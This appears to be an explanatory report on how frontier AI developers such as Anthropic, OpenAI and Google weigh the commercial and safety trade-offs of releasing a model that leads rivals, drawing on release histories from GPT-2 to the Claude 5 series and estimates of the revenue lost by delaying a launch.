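# How AI companies weigh the business risks of releasing a model more capable than their rivals' models

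## What are AI companies deciding when they release a model that is ahead of rivals'?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Now and then one of them finishes a model that is clearly better than anything the others sell, and must decide whether to offer it to customers, to which customers, when, and at what price. Selling the model brings in money, but it may also help rivals catch up or prompt a government to step in, and the company may have to answer for a kind of harm that weaker models could not cause.

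### How a frontier developer earns money

A developer spends a lot of money training a model before it can sell its use. Customers then pay for that use in roughly three ways.

Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription. The investor site InterCapital lists Anthropic's plans at $20 for Claude Pro and $100 to $200 for Claude Max. Software developers and businesses connect their own programs to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on open sale, as $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. Large organisations can also sign contracts that reserve a set amount of capacity at a fixed rate.

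The mix differs from company to company. Anthropic disclosed its mix in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from usage fees paid by businesses. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, and that the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. The company is small among consumers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

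Many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn writes that the company has been trying to move them to multiyear contracts with a fixed minimum spend, offering cheaper tokens in exchange.

### Why computing capacity limits what a developer can sell

Unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy, an AI model occupies specialised chips in a data centre for as long as it works on each answer, so a developer with no free chips cannot take on more work. "If the compute capacity is not there, Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence," said Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Rolfes says a developer in that position has to limit usage, put off new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere, possibly at a higher price.

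In the spring of 2026 Anthropic could not meet demand from software developers, so it capped their use and moved towards usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). In May it agreed with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, to take over all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. The same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paying plans, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. A month later capacity also affected the terms on which it released Claude Fable 5. Subscribers could use the model at no extra charge until 22 June, after which they would need to buy credits unless Anthropic had capacity to spare, the broadcaster Samaa TV reported.

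Customers also compete for chips with the company's own researchers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. A popular release can therefore leave fewer chips for developing the next model. But Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and owes much of that sum however little its customers use, so it needs products that sell. Its products are selling for now, with second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

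### The options between full release and none

Between selling a model to everyone and shelving it lie several arrangements, and a company can combine them.

General release makes a model available to any paying or registered user. It is the usual way to sell a model and reaches the most customers, but a company doesn't have to offer every form of access at once. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in April 2026 Meta offered its model Muse Spark free to the public through a website and an app but let only selected partners try the API.

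A company can also release a model to the general public with some abilities blocked. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic sells it to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Safeguards are measures that limit what people can do with a model, such as filters, monitoring and identity checks. Harmless work sometimes triggers them. When the safeguards flagged an API request to the earlier Fable 5, the customer received a refusal and could then have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, try instead, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

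Restricted access means only approved organisations or users get the model. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for this kind of access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

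Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, whether or not it ever sells the model. One motive is to speed up research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as having AI build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

With open weights, the developer publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can download and run it. The developer then earns no per-token fees from people who run their own copies, and it cannot recall those copies or keep its filters on them. Some companies have reason to accept this. Rolfes points to the chip maker Nvidia, which can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips. Meta's Muse Spark, by contrast, was the company's first model without open weights,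 according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

Finally, a company can delay a release until a set date or until a condition is met. When Anthropic first showed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, after judging that it had built them.

### Access, timing, price and publicity

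Releasing a model involves at least four decisions, which a company can make independently.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026 to wide publicity, but only about 50 organisations could use it. Everyone else could read about the thousands of software flaws it had found, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), that outsiders had seen only the model's successes and could not tell how often it raised false alarms. Competitors saw the publicity too, and OpenAI soon announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it would also keep from the general public.

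Restricted models do not always cost more than generally available ones. Mythos Preview, which was restricted, cost more than twice as much as Fable 5, according to Samaa TV. By November, the two versions of the 5.2 model cost the same, and their buyers differed only in whether they had been approved. Release timing also varied. Months passed between the restricted preview and the first general release, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on the same day.

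A company can change the price without changing anything else about its offer, and the listed price is only part of what a customer pays. In September, Anthropic kept the basic rates for Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 per million tokens but cut the charge for already processed material by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, still found that an average task in its tests cost 20% more with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic cut the basic rates by a fifth with version 5.2, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

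### How a lead is measured

A lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its rivals'. Analysts express it as a difference in test scores or as the number of months a rival needs to reach a score the leader already has.

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one number, the Intelligence Index. In the autumn of 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5.1, the forerunner of Fable 5.2, at 50. Meta's highest entry, Muse Wonder, was at 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. Scores also depend on the effort setting, which governs how long a model works before it answers. Muse Wonder scored 44 at "max" and 41 one step lower, while Fable 5.1 scored 50 at "xhigh". The 6-point gap is between two particular models, whereas a company's lead over the whole field is the gap between its best model and the best model from any rival. When Fable 5 came out in June, that lead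 was about 5 points.

A model that leads an overall index can trail on a single test. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had taken first place on Tau3-Bench Banking, which tests AI agents on banking tasks, with 52%. Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 each scored 51%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47%. A day earlier, the firm had ranked Fable 5.1 first on its overall index, with 66 points to 61 for the best models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. A bank that wanted an agent for banking tasks had reason to rank the companies differently from a buyer who looked only at the index.

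Much of the disagreement comes from the choice and weighting of tests. According to Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, version 5.0 of the index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and a model strong in one of these can be middling in another. The makeup of the index also changes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes it as a composite of ten tests, but The Decoder counted nine when Claude Opus 5 came out in July. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch, 60 in The Decoder's report and 62 in September. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and 50 in the later listing, and Muse Wonder fell from 52 to 44. Models do not usually get that much worse, so a revision of the index is the likely explanation. Scores from different months are therefore a poor guide to how a lead has changed, unless they come from the same version of the index.

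Safeguards make the measurement even less clear. In the tests of Fable 5, the filters flagged about 8% of the index's tasks, which then went to the older Opus 4.8. Some evaluators tried to score the new model alone, while others scored what a customer would receive. Neither group could test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Public scores don't cover models that stay inside the company, so a developer's real lead may be wider than its competitors can see.

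The highest-scoring model is not always the most expensive. In July, Opus 5 scored 61 points to Fable 5's 60, although Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists Opus 5's token prices at half of Fable 5's ($5 and $25 per million, against $10 and $50). The nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59. For a company setting a release date, how long a lead lasts may matter more than how large it is.

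### What a company stands to gain and lose

Anthropic's S-1 gives investors a partial list of risks, which range from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems that act on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is formally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

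| | Releasing first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gain: revenue and customers before any rival has an equal model | Loss: sales in the meantime, and the benefit of being first if a rival releases a comparable model (pre-emption) |
| Rivals | Loss: rivals can train their models on the new model's outputs (distillation), and may hurry and take less care (acceleration risk) | Gain: rivals have less to learn from. Loss: they have time to catch up |
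| Safety and blame | Gain: knowledge of how people use and misuse the model. Loss: liability and lost trust if it does new kinds of harm | Gain: time to build and test safeguards |
| Government | Loss: possible restrictions on the model or the company | Gain: time to consult officials before the public has the model |
| Computing capacity | Gain: income to pay for it. Loss: chips that research could have used | Gain: more chips for internal work. Loss: bills for capacity that earns nothing yet |

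## Why did companies hold back leading models before 2025, and what did it cost them?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a language model that was more capable than those available to the public. All three gave safety as a reason, but their commercial positions were very different, and waiting hurt their businesses to very different degrees.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

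OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a version less than a tenth of the size, keeping back the full model, the training data and the training code. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a passage with several coherent paragraphs, although a good result usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

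When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could build the same model themselves, but hoped that holding it back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters came out in May and August, and the full model followed in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, OpenAI partnered with four research institutions to study the models.

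Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A later survey rated the credibility of the model's different sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little risk beyond that of models people could already download. This added risk is now called marginal risk.

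However, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) monitored online forums where they expected misuse of GPT-2 to start. They found people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The researchers thought media attention to the announcement had prompted the discussion. By November they had seen no significant move from talk to action, though they acknowledged that their method could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

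The delay did not stop others from reproducing the technology. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a replica of the full model while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Some developers did follow OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator, Grover, and a student in Munich dropped a plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers.

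OpenAI gave up little revenue by withholding its model in 2019, because it had no commercial language model then and opened its first API only in June 2020. The decision did bring the company attention. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt, while others thought it a smart precaution. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

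Few companies copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that a staged release was not very useful for work that others could replicate so easily, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Developers instead began testing their models and adding safeguards before releasing them. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could point to software flaws the model had found, whereas OpenAI could only describe what people might do with GPT-2. A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but the parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

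### Google and LaMDA

Google had much more to lose from a bad release than OpenAI did. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Around 2018, an engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started a chatbot as a side project, first named Meena and later LaMDA. It could debate philosophy and make up puns about cows, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees.

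Google's Meena team asked in 2020 to release the chatbot, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, and they continued to refuse for two more years. In May 2021 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed the public two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but an engineer, Blake Lemoine, had begun arguing inside the company that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine says the controversy led Google to drop the plan.

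Google's executives worried about the company's reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In 2020 Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google's language model LaMDA also made things up, and users of tools built on it reported recommendations for restaurants that did not exist. A startup could survive such mistakes more easily than a company whose users relied on it for correct answers, and Google said it had to be more careful than smaller firms.

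Google also had to consider its search business, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2022. Google sells advertisements alongside lists of links, and nobody knew how many it could sell alongside a single written answer. Such answers might also take visitors away from the websites that Google depends on for material. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and now runs Microsoft's AI business, recalls the staff's disagreement in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He says about half expected the LaMDA model to stay unsafe, keep inventing facts and undermine search, while the other half thought it was the future of search.

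Google began losing people over the delay before any rival had launched. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left in late 2021 to found the chatbot company Character. Pichai had asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. Suleyman, also frustrated that Google would not launch it, left to co-found another AI company, Inflection.

### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

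OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google had reportedly declared a "code red", and Pichai was moving teams onto AI products. Soon after the launch, Lemoine predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would "bite the bullet" and release LaMDA if a competitor became a real threat. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA's technology.

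LaMDA still had its faults. Google said it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and, with so much excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. Before ChatGPT, Google could keep its search users without releasing LaMDA. ChatGPT gave those users another place to ask questions, and Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI with around $10 billion, was adding the technology to its search engine, Bing.

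Two days after the announcement, the news agency Reuters pointed out a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. In the ad, the chatbot was asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope, and it answered that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took those pictures in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

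The telescope error was only one cause of the $100 billion loss. Google had also held an event that day that disappointed investors, partly because it gave no details of how or when Bard's technology would reach the main search engine. Microsoft had shown a working product the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought Google had been slow to put AI into search and then made the mistake because it was rushing to catch up. On this reading, the loss was partly a result of having waited. The investor King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management thought the worries about Alphabet might be overblown, since Bing was still far behind Google in search.

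Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors. Some users soon reported disturbing conversations with it, so Microsoft limited the length of chats. Yet Microsoft's shares had risen about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. Investors were evidently judging more than accuracy. Google had much more of the search market to lose than Microsoft did, and much less to gain.

Google's leaders still disagree about whether they made a mistake. In October 2025, Pichai said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later and that releasing it any earlier would have carried a lot of risk, NDTV reported. In April 2026, he added that the internal version had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model to give better ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held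 Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a harsher account in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), saying, "We for sure messed up in that we underinvested." He also said the company had been too scared to offer people a chatbot because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. These are separate mistakes, since a company can withhold a model from the public and still spend heavily on its successor. Some of the ground Google lost to OpenAI may therefore be due to underinvestment rather than its decision about LaMDA.

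Google's loss was not permanent. By late 2025, analysts were praising its Gemini 3 model and OpenAI had declared a code red, as Google had earlier (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. If Altman is right, Google still had time to recover after ChatGPT came out. But Emarketer expected ChatGPT to have more American users than Gemini in 2026.

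### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director during the release of GPT-2. In March 2023, Anthropic disclosed that it had also held back a model. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

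Anthropic gave this example while explaining that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. But it also worried that if the most safety-conscious developers were too cautious, they would end up studying systems far behind the frontier, and their research would suffer. Waiting while ahead and releasing once others have drawn closer is one way to address both worries. Rivals can draw closer without catching up, however, and at least one reader asked at the time whether Claude had still been ahead of every public model when Anthropic released it.

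Anthropic gave no commercial reason for waiting, but its finances made it easier. The company was about a year old and did not yet depend on customers, because much of its early money had come from wealthy backers who shared its concern about safety. This soon changed. In April 2023, journalists reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available.

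By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which turned out to be ChatGPT. No one knows how likely Anthropic was to succeed. Missing the start of the consumer boom evidently did not shut the company out of the market, since it went on to earn most of its money from businesses.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version, Opus, beat rival models on most of the common tests. Some people in the AI safety community objected that the release broke an understanding. They say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would not advance the frontier and would release only the second-best models, and that it then changed course without admitting it. A year before the release, one of them had recalled an Anthropic employee saying the company planned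 to stay close to the leading developers so that its research would be relevant, but not to take the lead itself, because that might speed up the AI race.

The case for Anthropic rests largely on what it had put in writing. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic describes what it did with one model and says that it aims "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Neither remark is a promise about later models, and Anthropic spends much of the document arguing that safety research needs frontier systems. Claude 3 also may not have moved the frontier very far. A critic who thinks Anthropic has done great harm by speeding up AI conceded that its releases up to late 2024 were not major advances on the state of the art, and that it had arguably kept to its original position.

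Judging by the published record, Anthropic broke no commitment. The remaining complaint is about private conversations, which outsiders cannot check, although several people came away with the same impression, which is some evidence for it. Nobody had written down how large a lead was too large, whether the comparison was with models on sale or with those inside other companies, or who would decide. This left Anthropic free to compete, but it lost some trust among the people who had supported it because of its caution.

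### OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4

By August 2022 OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4, its strongest model yet. It worried about what it called acceleration risk, meaning that the release could make developers race, which would lower safety standards, worsen norms and speed up progress towards advanced AI. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company says this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

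OpenAI also recruited outside forecasters, judging their expertise by their results in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without delaying it further. It said the decision balanced reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. A longer wait would have been commercially awkward because Microsoft had already built a version of GPT-4 into Bing in February and Google was about to release Bard.

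OpenAI said recent launches had taught it that keeping quiet about a model has a limited effect when the model offers something new that people can easily use. ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, fits this description well. OpenAI released it while still preparing GPT-4, and Google's code red was a response to that weaker model. Holding back GPT-4 could do little to calm the race once OpenAI had released a less capable model in a form that anyone could try.

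The forecasts are also hard to use as a guide to how long a company should wait. OpenAI did not publish how many people it asked or how large they expected the effects to be, so readers cannot tell whether a six-month delay would have slowed rivals by a week or by most of a year. OpenAI called its method experimental. In a separate analysis of international effects, it concluded that GPT-4 would most likely have an effect by raising demand for competing products in other countries.

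### Judging the decisions without seeing the alternative

No one can know what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA in 2021. It might have given Google the users that ChatGPT later won, or it might have failed like Tay and damaged a much larger business. The people best placed to judge have a stake in the answer. Pichai is defending decisions made under his leadership, while Suleyman wanted to launch LaMDA and now works for a competitor. They also know how popular ChatGPT became, which Google's executives did not know when they decided against a release.

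GPT-2 comes closest to offering a comparison, because a replica of the full model was available for part of the time that OpenAI withheld the original. OpenAI's monitoring still found no serious misuse, which suggests that the last months of the delay prevented little harm, at least of the kind visible on public forums. This is weaker evidence about the first months, when copies were scarcer and researchers were using the time to study ways of detecting generated text.

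The 2022 Claude has no comparison case, and OpenAI's forecasters never learned whether they were right about a longer delay because the company did not try one. Formal models of racing can work out the results of both releasing a model and holding it back, but only by assuming how rivals would react. The sample is also skewed because it contains only models that companies chose to talk about or that employees described to journalists. It would not include a strong model that a company quietly shelved without suffering any harm.

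Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped holding back a model after competitors had caught up or narrowed the gap. Google announced Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic deployed Claude once public models had come closer to it. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after other developers had released larger models, although it said it was keeping to its original plan. But it launched GPT-4 while it was still ahead, even though its own forecasters had told it that waiting longer would slow the race.

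## How much revenue depends on having the best model?

OpenAI gave up almost no sales by withholding GPT-2, but by 2026 a leading developer could lose billions of dollars by delaying a release. Anthropic's filings for its share sale contain enough detail for a rough estimate of that loss. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, reports revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September. Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.38 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

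Recent models probably brought in most of this money, since Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between June and September. But if versions less than six months old earned 80% of the quarter's revenue, Anthropic would not necessarily have lost 80% without them, because many of the customers were already paying for an older Claude model and would have kept using it. A company that replaces its whole range twice a year will earn nearly all its money from recent versions, even if each is barely better than the last.

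Delaying a release costs a company only the difference between what the new model would have earned and what the old one earns in the same weeks. Some of this extra revenue comes from new customers and from people who would otherwise have used a rival. The rest comes from existing customers who use more or pay more. For example, a customer who moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5 paid double for the same number of tokens.

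### Estimating the cost of a delay

A company with revenue of $16.96 billion a quarter takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a new version would raise total revenue by 20%, the company forgoes about $260 million for each week it delays release, or about $1.6 billion over six weeks. Treating 80% of revenue as lost would put the six-week figure at $6.3 billion, four times as much.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed lift:

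| Lift in revenue from the new version | Six-week delay | Twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 40% | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

A lift of 20% looks modest compared with Anthropic's 144% revenue growth in the second quarter of 2026, but large compared with its growth in the autumn. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* that annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, about 18% above the third quarter's pace. That growth combines the effects of new models, lower prices and businesses' growing use of AI.

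The calculation also assumes that customers adopt the new version at once. If they adopt it gradually, the company loses the same total, only later, as long as the model stays on sale long enough to reach its full effect on sales. A delay that also pushes back the next model costs more, because the company then loses six weeks of that model's extra sales too.

A company can lose more money from a rival releasing first than from the delay itself. If a rival released a comparable model during the six weeks, and this halved the lift from 20% to 10% for the following 20 weeks, Anthropic would lose $2.6 billion on top of the $1.6 billion from the delay.

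Anthropic does not keep all the revenue it reports. Some customers buy Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic records those sales gross, counting the full price the customer pays, including the platform's share. Losing one of those sales therefore costs Anthropic less than the revenue figure suggests.

### What usage data show about switching

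OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, a preliminary paper based on OpenRouter data, Boston University economist Andrey Fradkin (2025) reports that new models gain users rapidly and that their use levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others mainly take use away from competing models. Many apps also use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing.

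The speed of adoption matters to a company deciding whether to delay a release, because most of the extra revenue would come soon after launch. The revenue increase varies between releases, so no single estimate applies to every model. And because customers can use several developers' models at once (multi-homing), a developer can lose much of a customer's work to a rival without losing the customer.

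Fradkin thinks the patterns suggest that models differ both in overall quality and in the uses they suit. These differences would let developers keep customers and some control over prices even as rivals improve. He does not conclude that the best model wins the whole market. The second-best model overall can still be the best choice for a particular job or budget.

It is harder to tell whether early users stay. Total use can level off because the same people keep using a model, or because newcomers replace those who leave. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. This suggests that they had not left in large numbers. But businesses everywhere were using more AI, and large accounts dominate the total, with 74% of revenue coming from about 11,900 customers who each spent at least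 $100,000 over 12 months. The retention figure doesn't show whether customers who came for a new model stayed after a better one appeared.

OpenRouter's users probably switch models more readily than most customers, since the service makes it easy. A large company may have much more to undo. PitchBook made this argument in *Anthropic* (June 2026). It estimated that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months but expected switching costs to last longer. Businesses had built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and publish their software, and PitchBook did not expect them to remove it just because another model scored higher.

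### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. The company added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Most of that increase may have come from growth that had already happened by July. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that monthly sales barely grew between July and September. That estimate fits other figures, since annualised revenue was about $65 billion in July, or $5.4 billion a month, and the quarter averaged only slightly more, at about $5.7 billion a month.

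OpenAI was gaining at the same time. Its coding tool, Codex, grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Claude Code grew 5.2%, according to tracking data in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网. OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses had risen about 50% since the quarter began, compared with 35% for the company as a whole.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within about two weeks, the model accounted for roughly 13% of businesses' AI spending on OpenRouter, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable models, according to *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), by the technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic had processed more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent to the two companies between January and June, but OpenAI processed about 65% in the first week of September. Reuters then reported that Anthropic was considering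 bringing forward its next release, a week after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development.

The timing makes it unlikely that Astra caused the slow quarter. Claude Code's growth had already slowed in July, and Astra was on sale for less than four weeks of the quarter. Anthropic's models still led Artificial Analysis' index in July, when the slowdown began, and at the start of September.

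Customers may have judged the models differently from the index. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models was poor for a time compared with its rivals', and says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. He also points to problems with Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable customers. If he is right, Anthropic had the highest score but not the model that many customers most wanted to use.

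Part of the slowdown may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's models. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest spenders on AI peaked in July, based on data from the payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 85,000 American businesses. Such a pause would affect the revenue of a supplier that depends on a few very large customers, even if it had the best model. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that use is seasonally weak in the third quarter. And Claude Code had already won over many of the developers who were easiest to attract.

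Ramp's data also suggest that few customers abandoned Anthropic. By the end of the autumn, 44.8% of the American businesses in its data that paid for AI were paying Anthropic, which had led OpenAI on this measure for six months in a row, according to 中财网's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on broker research. Those six months include the slow quarter, when OpenAI overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter.

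These figures are compatible because Ramp counted the businesses that paid each company anything, while OpenRouter measured how much work each company received. Many customers could have kept paying Anthropic while giving OpenAI a larger share of their tasks. Sacra says companies often use both suppliers and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

OpenAI had also been through a weak period. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, at $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, but OpenAI kept its huge consumer business and was growing quickly again by August. Anthropic then recovered too, and its share on OpenRouter rose from 13.3% to 34.8%. Falling behind for a few months did not destroy either business. PitchBook's view holds up fairly well for existing customers, but switching costs did much less to protect Anthropic's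 share of new work.

### Price, distribution and capacity

The most capable model does not always sell best. 机器之心 reported that Fable 5 was stuck at about 11% of business spending on OpenRouter two months after its release, because many businesses found the cheaper Opus 5 good enough. If most buyers of a new flagship would have been content with the company's second-best model, delaying the flagship loses the company less revenue than the flagship's sales figures suggest.

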